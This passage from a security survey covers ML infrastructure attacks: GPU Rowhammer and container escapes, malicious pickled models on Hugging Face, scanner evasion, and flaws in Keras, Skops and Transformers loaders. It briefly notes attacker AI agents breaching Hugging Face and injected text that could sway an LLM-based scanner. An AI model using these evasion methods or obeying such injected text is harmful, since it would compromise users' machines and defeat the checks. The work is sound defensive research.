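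That advice is good, but following it would limit the attacks rather than rule them out. The IOMMU would have stopped the attacks that used detected errors, which were much more common than silent ones. It did not stop the attack that used the silent error, because that attack relied on values the driver did not check. One silent error on one card is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find one, although the A5000 was more vulnerable and had two triple flips in the tests without ECC. Monitoring also has gaps, because the card's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand.

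### Containers with access to a GPU

An attacker may not need Rowhammer to escape to the host. Many ML services run each customer's program in a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the host's operating system. To connect containers to the GPU, parts of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit run as root on the host while handling a container image that the customer may have written.

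Researchers at Wiz found two serious flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit. In the first, CVE-2024-0132, a malicious container image could change where a file path led after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it, and so gain access to the host's files. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete, and the company had to fix a bypass, CVE-2025-23359, in February 2025.

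The other flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025. The toolkit started a privileged helper program that inherited settings from the container image. One such setting makes Linux load an extra library when a program starts, so the image could supply its own code and have the host run it as root.

These flaws were far easier to exploit than weak memory cells because they worked with any type of memory on the card and required no days-long preparation. But an update removes them, whereas an operator who has an A6000 with weak memory cells can only reduce the risk or replace the card.

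### Confidential computing

All the protections so far require the customer to trust whoever runs the host. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100 generation of GPUs, is for customers who don't trust the host's operator. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they send each other. The GPU also signs a report that lets the customer check that the GPU is genuine and running in confidential computing mode.

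In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to establish how NVIDIA's confidential mode works. They studied the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver, the messages passing between the closed parts, and patents written in deliberately broad language. The evidence was not always consistent. For example, NVIDIA staff said in a talk that one security processor sets up the confidential mode, but according to the patents a different one does. The team concluded that this discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but customers can't verify even such basic facts from the documentation.

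They also found that NVIDIA had added encryption on top of several older ways of moving data, each with its own format, so a reviewer has to examine each one separately. They tested these paths for leaks and reported their findings to NVIDIA. In the *GPUBreach* paper, Lin and colleagues mention recent work showing that details of the messages between CPU and GPU can leak information even in confidential mode.

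The mode has limits by design. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and that the later B100 encrypts both. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against someone who opens the chip's packaging to probe it, or against a host that switches the machine off. The GPU also depends on the CPU's protection. Anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can control the GPU, and researchers have found a series of flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that protect such machines.

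The mode should give some protection against Rowhammer because it assigns a whole GPU to one customer, which keeps other customers' data out of that GPU's memory. It is unknown whether GPUBreach would work from inside the mode.

Hobbyists can carry out some physical attacks. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, Kate (2026) describes disturbing an NVIDIA chip's power supply at the right moment to alter the fuses that permanently record its settings. The cryptocurrency-mining card had the same chip as the A100, but with most of its memory and several features disabled. Afterwards it had 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 8. Kate owned the card and wanted a faster one. The chip is older than the H100, but the H100 also relies on fuses, which hold the key that proves its identity, so the technique deserves testing there.

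### TPUs and other accelerators

Public security research on other kinds of ML chip is scarce. Gu and colleagues cite confidential computing designs for two of these kinds, IPUs and NPUs, but those projects proposed new protections and did not search existing products for flaws. In *TPUXtract* (2024), researchers at North Carolina State University worked out the structure of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for embedded devices, by measuring its electromagnetic signals. The attack requires a probe next to the chip.

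There seems to be no published equivalent of LeftoverLocals or the Rowhammer series for the TPUs in Google's data centres or for Amazon's Trainium chips. One likely reason is that researchers have less access to these chips. The Toronto group owned its A6000 and could crash it repeatedly, rewrite its firmware settings and read its driver's source code. An outsider can normally only rent a data-centre TPU, under terms that may forbid such experiments. The lack of published flaws is therefore only weak evidence that these chips isolate their users well.

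### Who is exposed

LeftoverLocals and the Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted chatbot can't do this without first exploiting another flaw, such as a memory error in one of the service's GPU programs. Reading someone else's data also requires the victim to be using the same GPU, as on a university server with many accounts or a service that divides each card among its customers. The large cloud companies usually rent out whole GPUs or partition them strictly, and their most powerful GPUs use HBM, on which the Rowhammer researchers found no bit flips.

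GPUBreach and GPUThor widened the group at risk, because an attacker targeting the host computer does not need a second user on the card. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* argues that most GPUs used for AI run some untrusted code, such as downloaded models, packages and AI agents. This is true of packages and of agents that can write and run their own GPU programs, but not of all models, because safetensors weights cannot launch an attacker's kernel.

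Any program installed on a single-user workstation with an A6000 could therefore attack it through the GPU, though malware running under the owner's account could already steal their files without using the GPU. The danger is greater where a GPU program is supposed to be confined, as in a container or on a shared cluster. OSG advised its members to deal first with shared machines, cards with GDDR6 memory and systems that let users run any GPU program. Its pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6, but NVIDIA had not confirmed either model as vulnerable.

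## Malicious models on public hubs and the scanners meant to catch them, 2024 to 2026

An attacker without an account on a victim's GPU server can still publish a malicious pickled model and wait for the victim to load it. Trail of Bits had warned of this in 2021, and by 2024 several groups were searching Hugging Face for such models. They found some, though not many, and a good share were other researchers' tests. The hub's scanners recognised most of the crude attacks, but they also flagged many harmless files, and researchers kept finding ways to evade them.

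### What the searches found

In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a system that scanned every new upload several times a day, but doesn't give the number of models scanned. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, counted 555,755 model repositories on the site that March. If JFrog had scanned all of them, it would have found roughly one malicious model in every 5,600.

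The largest study with a known denominator is by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*. They ran a tool called MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug works in four steps:

1. It takes each pickle apart with Fickling, and extracts the Python code from Keras "Lambda" layers, which can also hold a program.
2. It looks for functions that an attacker might use, such as those that run system commands or open network connections.
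3. It traces where data goes. A program that reads a password is not necessarily hostile, and neither is one that contacts a server, but a program that sends the password to the server probably is. The tool also compares the code with known malicious patterns.
4. Researchers read whatever remains.

MalHug scanned 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,800. Of the malicious models, 76 were pickles and 15 were Keras models. It also scanned 176,386 datasets and found nine with a malicious loading script, a Python program that Hugging Face's library at the time ran by default when someone loaded the dataset.

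Casey and colleagues took the riskier approach of loading the models. They loaded 12,973 inside containers and recorded the Python functions and operating system services each one used. Their tool flagged 86 files. Loading 72 of these had only opened and closed a network connection to the same machine, and the other 14 were malicious.

| Source | Method | Coverage | Malicious items found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
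| JFrog, 2024 | Automated scans of uploads | Not stated | About 100 models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Code analysis, then manual review | 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets | 91 models and 9 dataset scripts |
| Casey and colleagues | Loading each model and tracing it | 12,973 models | 14 model files |

Adding these numbers together would probably count some uploads more than once. Nine of the 14 files in the Casey study contained the same program with different network addresses, and the code matches a model that Zhao's group also describes. The rates vary too. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog count, of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million.

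All the counts are also minimums, since a search finds only the attacks its method can detect. Casey and colleagues checked for misses by reading a random sample of 383 models and found nothing malicious. This is weak reassurance, because if one model in 1,000 were malicious, a sample of that size would contain none about two times in three.

### Tests and real attacks

JFrog reported that the roughly 100 models contained "real, harmful payloads". This is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same report that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that they could run code. Some only opened the calculator. According to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, JFrog later put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10.

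The best-known of them, from an account named baller423, opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. A reverse shell is a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's computer. After that model was removed, the same program appeared in models from an account named star23, one of which carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and let the program connect, but the connection closed a day later before anyone had sent a command.

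This looks more like an experiment than a crime, but users complained about another of star23's models, so some people had evidently run it. Whoever controlled the address it connected to could have taken over their machines. JFrog says researchers should not publish working attacks that connect to real addresses, which seems right.

The research data also included tests. The model that Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate their method came from an account named MustEr, which JFrog's team had used to upload a test model. Zhao's group acknowledge that the models they found include proofs of concept. In the Casey study, three files opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a directory, and one printed "pwnd!".

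In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs announced two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face had removed within a day of the firm's report. These too looked like tests of a new technique. Whoever made them used an unusual compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, so an ordinary user who tried to load one would have got an error without being infected.

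Zhao's group found the clearest case of theft in these studies, a dataset loading script that copied passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server.

By 2026 criminals were also using Hugging Face as ordinary file storage. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* reports that they hosted malicious phone apps as datasets, and that a replacement appeared almost immediately after the first repository vanished. Pickle scanners don't help detect malicious phone apps. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* describes password-stealing software in a repository that impersonated OpenAI.

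Hubs process the files people upload, which exposes the hubs themselves to attack, as HiddenLayer had shown with the safetensors converter. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an attacker's AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the company's data-processing pipeline, and stole internal credentials over a weekend. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

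### How Hugging Face checks a pickle

The main tool is picklescan, a free program written by an independent developer. It handles a file in roughly this order:

1. It finds the pickle, which in a PyTorch file usually sits inside a ZIP archive.
2. It reads the opcodes without executing them.
3. It lists every function or class that the file asks Python to import.
4. It compares each name with its lists. Some names count as dangerous, such as the function that runs system commands. Others count as harmless, such as the ones PyTorch uses to rebuild tensors. Anything else is suspicious.

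Hugging Face adds a label to the list of imports it displays. It also runs scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, the antivirus program ClamAV, and VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines. Antivirus programs mostly look for known malware, so they miss most malicious pickles. ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files in one 2026 test.

Users can still download a file that has been labelled unsafe. ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face considered banning pickle or doing nothing, but chose instead to allow it and make it as safe as possible. A ban would have removed many legitimate models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickled models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

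### Why a denylist cannot be complete

A scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions can catch every attack only if the list includes every function that could do harm on the victim's machine.

Nobody can write such a list, because D includes functions in Python's standard library and in every other package the victim has installed, and the scanner's developer can't know which packages those are. D also grows whenever one of those packages adds a feature. The attacker needs just one function that is in D but missing from L. Picklescan is free, so the attacker can also test a file against the scanner as many times as necessary before uploading the file. Researchers at Checkmarx had already found functions missing from picklescan's list when ReversingLabs published its report.

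Lengthening the list also produces more false alarms because, as with TensorFlow's operations, harmless models need some of the same functions. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but YOLO models use it to rebuild themselves. Zhao and colleagues examined 3,775 uses of getattr in models and found none that were malicious. In the 2026 survey of popular repositories, Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless and most were YOLO models.

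A scanner with an allowlist flags anything it doesn't recognise, so its developers don't need to predict attacks. But machine learning models use a huge variety of libraries, so the scanner raises alerts constantly. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that strict allowlists delay projects and lead developers to switch the checks off, and that a denylist maintained by a dedicated research team is a better compromise. JFrog sells that service, but its complaint about allowlists is fair. In the Qin group's main test, Fickling, using its default allowlist, flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it scanned.

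### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even a perfect list would be useless if the scanner missed the dangerous import. The scanner has to find every pickle that the loader would run and parse it as the loader does.

In the two malicious models it reported, ReversingLabs found a mismatch between how Picklescan and Python read a pickle file. The malicious instructions came first, and the rest of the file was broken. Python executes a pickle one opcode at a time, so it ran the attack before it reached the fault and stopped with an error. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. To confirm this, the firm made a harmless pickle that wrote a text file, then damaged the pickle just before its end. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the pickle also produced an error, but only after writing the text file. Picklescan's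 developers have since fixed this.

JFrog reported three more flaws to picklescan's developer in June 2025. He fixed them that September, and JFrog published the details in December. Two were mismatches of the same kind:

- Picklescan trusted a file's extension when deciding how to read it, while PyTorch looks at the contents. A misleading name could make the scan fail.
- Picklescan gave up on an archive with an incorrect checksum. PyTorch ignores the checksum and loads the model.
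- Picklescan looked for the exact names of dangerous modules, so an import from deeper inside one of them received the milder label "suspicious".

JFrog recommends treating a failed scan as a failed test and removing the model. This rule would have blocked the broken files and attacks using the first two flaws, because picklescan reported an error in each case. It would also remove many harmless models. Among 10,125 files that might have contained pickles in the Qin group's survey, 1,266 had no valid result from Hugging Face's scan. The group found that 685 of these were pickles, none of them malicious.

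### Looking beyond names

Two research groups tried in 2026 to replace lists of names with something better. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, trained a classifier on how often each opcode appears. If a file contains nᵢ copies of opcode i, the classifier receives the fractions

fᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

and nothing else. A short program hidden in a model can shift these proportions, whichever functions it calls. The training and test data came from 727 files on Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious.

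Their headline result is an F1 score of 90.01%, against 19.15% for picklescan. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. The comparison is not like for like. The published rates match a test set of 146 files in which the classifier caught 14 of 16 malicious files and raised four false alarms, and that gives 28/34, or about 82%. The 90.01% comes from averaging this with a second F1 score for recognising harmless files. Picklescan's figure has no such average in it.

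SafePickle caught nine files that other researchers had designed to defeat scanners. It did worse on unfamiliar data, wrongly flagging about 39% of the harmless files in a set collected for another study, compared with about 7% for picklescan. An attacker could also try to imitate the opcode proportions of a normal model, a problem Ohayon and colleagues leave to future work.

DITTO, the scanner from the Qin group, tracks how the pickle uses each import. It lets the framework's own loader find the pickle, which removes the main source of mismatches, and then intercepts the pickle before Python can run it. Like Fickling, it simulates the pickle machine instead of calling risky functions. It then discards every step unrelated to a risky import. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two, fetching eval and calling it on the attacker's text. DITTO then uses a large language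 model to classify whether the remaining steps are part of normally rebuilding a model.

The group tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It finished scanning all of them, missed no attacks and raised about seven false alarms per run, a rate of 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per model, around 20 times as long as picklescan.

The result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In about a third of the false alarms, the default model's explanation correctly described the file as harmless, but its verdict was still malicious. Text inside a hostile pickle also reaches the language model and could manipulate its verdict, which is a new risk. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, but a single attempt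 is weak evidence. The sample of 92 malicious files is also small. Even if they were typical of future attacks, a scanner that missed 1% of attacks would have about a 40% chance of catching all 92.

### Scanners under test

Scores like F1 leave out the files on which a scanner reaches no verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, at the online marketplace eBay, measured this separately. They built 170 artificial files and grouped variants of the same file together, which gave 70 malicious groups, 65 harmless ones and 10 that were deliberately malformed. Leaving out the malformed groups, the results were:

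| Scanner | Groups with a verdict, out of 135 | Attacks missed among its verdicts | Harmless groups wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 67 (49.6%) | 0 | 0 of 45 |
| Fickling | 110 (81.5%) | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| ModelAudit | 135 (100%) | 0 | 60 of 65 |

ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, had a perfect F1 score on the groups it classified, but it reached no verdict on half of all groups, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. Fickling and ModelAudit flagged all 48, but this is weak evidence that they can tell malicious files from harmless ones, since they flagged nearly everything. At least one of the three scanners flagged every malicious group, but the same was true of 60 of the 65 harmless groups. The harmless files were a hard test because many used the kind of custom loading code that a cautious scanner should treat as suspicious.

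Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested how well scanners handle attacks designed to evade them. They made 3,000 malicious models, 1,000 for each of three methods, and ran five free tools on them. The tools missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests, but results varied widely. Picklescan and ModelScan each missed all 3,000 malicious models, while PyTorch's restricted loader stopped 68%. Fickling caught all of them but also flagged 94% of harmless models. ModelTracer, which runs the model and watches what it does, as in the Casey study, performed best, catching 89% with no false alarms.

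The group also uploaded a few examples to four hubs. On Hugging Face, one method got past all five scanners, while picklescan marked the other two methods as suspicious. The claim to have evaded four hubs is somewhat overstated, because GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models and OpenCSG's scanner never ran. Each method also needs the victim to follow an instruction beyond loading the model. Someone willing to do that already trusts the attacker a good deal, and a scanner that examines only the model file may have little chance of helping.

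Picklescan appears in several of these papers, with wildly different results:

| Test files | Harmless files that picklescan flagged | Malicious files that it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 100% of 648 | 3% of 79 |
| Ohayon and colleagues, another study's collection | 7% of 255 | 3% of 82 |
| Qin and colleagues | 29% of those scanned, out of 959 | None of those scanned, out of 92 |
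| Pradhan and colleagues | None of 3,000 | 100% of 3,000 |

The choice of files probably explains most of this. The Pradhan group picked harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed, so it isn't surprising that picklescan passed them again. A rate of 100% suggests that Ohayon's group collected files that scanners tended to flag. The papers may also differ in whether a "suspicious" label counts as an alarm. A figure for picklescan's accuracy means little without a description of the files tested.

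### False alarms when attacks are rare

When malicious models are rare, a scanner with a low false alarm rate can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. For example, if a hub had 3 million models, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that caught every malicious model but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise about 30,000 false alarms and 100 real ones.

- It flags all 100 malicious models.
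- It also flags 1% of the other 2,999,900, which is 29,999.
- Of its 30,099 alarms, 100 are correct. That is about 0.33%, or one in 300.

In general, if a fraction p of models is malicious and the scanner flags a fraction h of the malicious models and a fraction a of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

hp / (hp + a(1 − p))

Because p is so small, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on a, the rate at which the scanner flags harmless models. The detection rate h is already 1, so it cannot improve. Cutting a to DITTO's 0.7% raises the share only to 0.47%. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 30,000, and none of the 2026 studies tested enough harmless files to measure a rate that low.

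The example is a little too pessimistic, because a pickle scanner would not flag a repository that contains only safetensors files. If one model in ten used the pickle format and all 100 attacks were among them, the scanner would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and 3.2% of all its alarms would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 500 hours to check them. A company could assign someone to do that, but an individual user who sees a warning has no reviewer to ask and will usually be right to guess that the model is harmless.

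### The case for scanning anyway

Defenders of scanning argue that it catches crude attacks with little computing time and makes other attacks harder, but they don't claim that it stops a skilled attacker. JFrog calls it a first layer. There is decent evidence for the claim about crude attacks, since most of the malicious models found so far were crude. The same reverse shell appeared under several accounts with only the address changed, and many files called functions that have been on every denylist for years. At 0.2 seconds per file, one computer could run picklescan on 3 million files in a week.

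Scanning also helps after someone publishes a new attack, because developers can update the scanner and recheck every old upload. The attacker then has to find another method, which is easy for a researcher but perhaps not for someone copying code from a forum.

The high detection rates are weaker evidence of how well scanners work than they seem, because scanners helped assemble the collections of malicious files. MalHug, for example, used code from Fickling and ModelScan to choose which models to examine. Attacks that those tools could not recognise would probably be missing from the data, so nobody knows how many there are.

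A "safe" label may also do some harm if it leads people to load a file they would otherwise have avoided. Hugging Face could reduce that risk by changing the label to "no known threats found". JFrog advises companies to isolate models in a sandbox and accept only safer formats such as safetensors, rather than depend on scanning alone.

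## Safe loading modes and formats without pickle, 2025 to 2026

A company that follows JFrog's advice not to rely on scanning can limit what a model file can do when it loads. PyTorch's developers made a restricted loader the default, Keras's developers added a "safe mode", and many publishers moved to formats that don't use pickle. These changes stopped the easiest attacks, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers and criminals found others, mostly through the parts of a model that specify which code or instructions the loading program should use.

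### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch 1.13, released in 2022, added an option called weights_only to torch.load. When the option is on, PyTorch reads the pickle with its own restricted loader, which accepts only a short allowlist of functions and classes, mostly those needed to rebuild tensors. A state_dict, the usual dictionary of named weights, loads normally. A whole pickled model with custom classes usually fails to load unless the user adds those classes to the allowlist.

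For about two years the option was off by default, so it protected only people who knew about it. PyTorch 2.6 turned it on by default, but some libraries explicitly turn it off. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library whose models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's allowlist. Flair's developers disabled the restriction to keep their own loading function working, and people who call that function may never learn that the restriction is off.

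In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run arbitrary code even with weights_only switched on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6. People who had turned on the restricted loader in an older version were therefore still exposed to this flaw, but those who got it by default were not. The memory-corruption flaw disclosed in January 2026 was a different kind of failure, a mistake in the code that reads the file. An allowlist can't prevent such mistakes because it only limits which functions a file can name.

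### How many models still use pickle

Between January 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted ten times how many Hugging Face repositories had at least 1,000 downloads a month. The count grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last count, 44.9% of the repositories contained a pickled model, and those repositories had about 2.1 billion downloads a month.

That figure overstates how much people depend on pickle. About 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, which many users will have loaded instead. The other 400 million or so came from repositories that had only pickle files, including 29 of the site's 100 most downloaded.

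To see how many pickle-only repositories the weights-only loader could handle, the researchers listed the functions referenced by each file in the 1,500 most popular ones. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that needed something outside PyTorch's default allowlist. Only 36 distinct names were missing from the allowlist, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Some of the 219 repositories may still have had weights that would load, because a repository was counted even if only one of its files failed.

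Newer repositories use pickle much less. In the Qin group's survey, described in the previous section, 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 contained pickled models. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from Kellas and colleagues, who counted repositories of any age. But the gap suggests that many of the remaining pickled models are in older repositories, whose owners have little reason to convert them.

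### PickleBall: an allowlist for each library

PyTorch's allowlist has to suit everyone, so it is short. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library. An engineer who loads a flair model already trusts flair's source code, and that code shows what a flair model should contain. PickleBall analyses the source without running it:

1. It starts with the class that the library's loading function is supposed to return, and puts it in a queue.
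2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall finds the function that the method returns and adds it to two lists, "allowed imports" and "allowed invocations". It then queues the types of that function's arguments.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the allowed imports, and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
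4. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

Suppose a library has a Model class with one attribute, a tensor, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. Apart from built-in types such as text, the policy lets a pickle import only Model and the weight-reading function, and call only the weight-reading function. A pickle therefore can't import or call a function that runs system commands.

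A replacement for Python's unpickler then enforces the policy. When a file references a forbidden item, PickleBall puts an inert stub in its place and continues loading. If anything later tries to use the stub, it raises a security error. PickleBall doesn't reject the file immediately because the analysis inevitably misses some harmless types. Python lets a program attach new attributes to an object at any time, and flair users, for instance, can store notes about training in a finished model. Twelve flair models loaded successfully because nothing tried to use the notes.

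The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

| Library | Models | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

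PyTorch's loader worked for either all of a library's models or none of them. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models. The researchers attributed these to inconsistent naming, with the same class appearing under its full name in the policy and a shortened name in the file. Fixing this could raise PickleBall's success rate to as much as 97%.

PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models in the test, but so did the weights-only loader, and none of the models was designed to beat PickleBall. Two scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall loads more models than the weights-only loader because it permits more. Its policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports, of which 61 to 64 could be called as functions. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, as Slaviero did with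 a four-item allowlist in 2011. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall but leave the question open.

The tool took a median of 14 seconds to make a policy, which it must do once per library version, and enforcing the policy slowed unpickling by a median of 1.75%. The analysis worked on five of the 16 libraries only after the researchers edited their source code by hand. For the tool to be widely used, library developers would probably have to generate the policies themselves and ship them with each release.

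### Why a JSON file can still run code

Replacing pickle with JSON seems like a more thorough solution, because JSON has no opcodes and can only hold text, numbers, lists and the like. But the program that reads the file decides what the text means. Consider this harmless entry:

`{"module": "math", "function": "sqrt", "arguments": [9]}`

A loader that imports Python's math module, fetches its sqrt function and calls it on 9 performs the same operations as pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes. An attacker could replace "math" and "sqrt" with the names of a more dangerous module and function.

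Digregorio and colleagues read the source code for two supposedly secure model formats and found six flaws, three in each, that let a model run arbitrary code as it loaded. One format was .keras, a ZIP archive containing a JSON description of the model's layers. The other was Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models.

Keras's safe mode was designed to block Lambda layers, which can contain compiled Python code, but it did much less to check ordinary layers. The JSON description in a model file gave each layer's module and class. A hostile file could instead name a Python function that starts other programs, and Keras would treat it as a layer. Keras 3.9 fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-1550) by importing only from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

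An attacker could turn off Keras's safe mode using Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer could refer to an existing function without containing any code, so a model could call the internal function that switched safe mode off, then call another to load a second, unrestricted model. Keras's developers responded by limiting what a file could fetch from the trusted modules and blocking several internal functions by name. A JFrog researcher had independently reported a related attack that made Keras download files.

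The third Keras flaw was that Keras silently ignored safe mode when a user loaded an older HDF5 model. Google's security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. It told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Keras's developers still fixed the problem in version 3.11.3, which applies safe mode to HDF5 files.

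Skops listed any unfamiliar types in a file and refused to load them without the user's approval. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one field of the file but acted on another, so a user could approve a harmless type, such as a whole number, while the file reached a dangerous function. The third flaw was in a feature for writing a model's documentation, which assumed that any file that wasn't a ZIP archive was an old joblib file and unpickled it without warning. The developers fixed all three, and the documentation feature now needs explicit permission to use pickle.

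The researchers uploaded their test attacks to Hugging Face with its permission. The hub labeled the files for the two field-checking flaws "Safe", even though none of its scanners supported the Skops format.

An even more direct mistake turned up in Transformers in December 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a checkpoint conversion tool that ran text from the user's file as Python code.

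### What people think "safe" means

Digregorio and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they would be loading a shared model in different ways, on a scale from 1 to 10. They didn't tell participants that the survey was about security. The results cover 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models:

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
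| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

The researchers call the trust in safe mode misplaced. Their findings partly support this, but safe mode does block the simplest attack, and people were right to prefer it. With protection off, PyTorch uses unrestricted pickle, which is at least as dangerous as Keras without safe mode, yet far fewer people worried about the PyTorch setting. The names probably explain some of this, since "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning and "weights_only=False" sounds like a technical detail. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for ML developers in general.

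### What a safer format gives up

The survey of frameworks shows what users lose with each of the more restricted options:

| Framework | More restricted option | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | Weights-only loading | The model's code must come from elsewhere |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoints | The model's code must come from elsewhere |
| Keras | .keras file with safe mode | Lambda layers that contain code; custom classes need registering |
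| scikit-learn | Skops | The user must review unfamiliar types |
| scikit-learn | ONNX | Many models can't be converted, and the result is mainly for making predictions |
| XGBoost | JSON | Some settings needed to resume training |

XGBoost, a library for models made of many decision trees, saves complete models as JSON, and Digregorio and colleagues found nothing executable in these files, so JSON itself isn't the problem. An XGBoost model always has the same kind of structure, so the library can supply all the code and the file only has to supply the numbers. Keras, by contrast, has to support layers that its developers have never seen, so its files need a way to specify which code implements each layer. ONNX is in between, with a fixed set of operations that developers can extend.

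A restricted format therefore causes few problems for a kind of model that has stopped changing much, but many for experimental work. Large language models are closer to the first case. Kellas and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA-4, Alibaba's Qwen-3 and DeepSeek's R1 were all released in safetensors. But people who retrained those models sometimes published an extra pickle file containing their training settings, which exposed anyone who loaded everything in the repository to the risks of pickle again.

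Libraries also keep supporting old formats for compatibility. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most versions of Keras 3 after the security fixes came out. As long as people use old versions and old files, developers have to keep the code that reads the old formats, and that code caused one of the flaws in each library.

### Code that arrives beside the weights

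When a new architecture's code comes as Python files beside the weights, Hugging Face's libraries use the trust_remote_code setting to stop those files from running without permission. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* points out that companies write policies around this setting and scanners search source code for it. The configuration flaw that the firm found, which fetched a hostile attention kernel, bypassed the setting completely. ZeroPath, another security firm, counts the flaw among at least four such bypasses in Hugging Face's software.

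OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in the Transformers 5.2.0 code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. LightGlue loads a second model, and for that model the code took the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration file, which the attacker had written, instead of from the user. The attacker's code would therefore run even if the user had explicitly refused to allow it.

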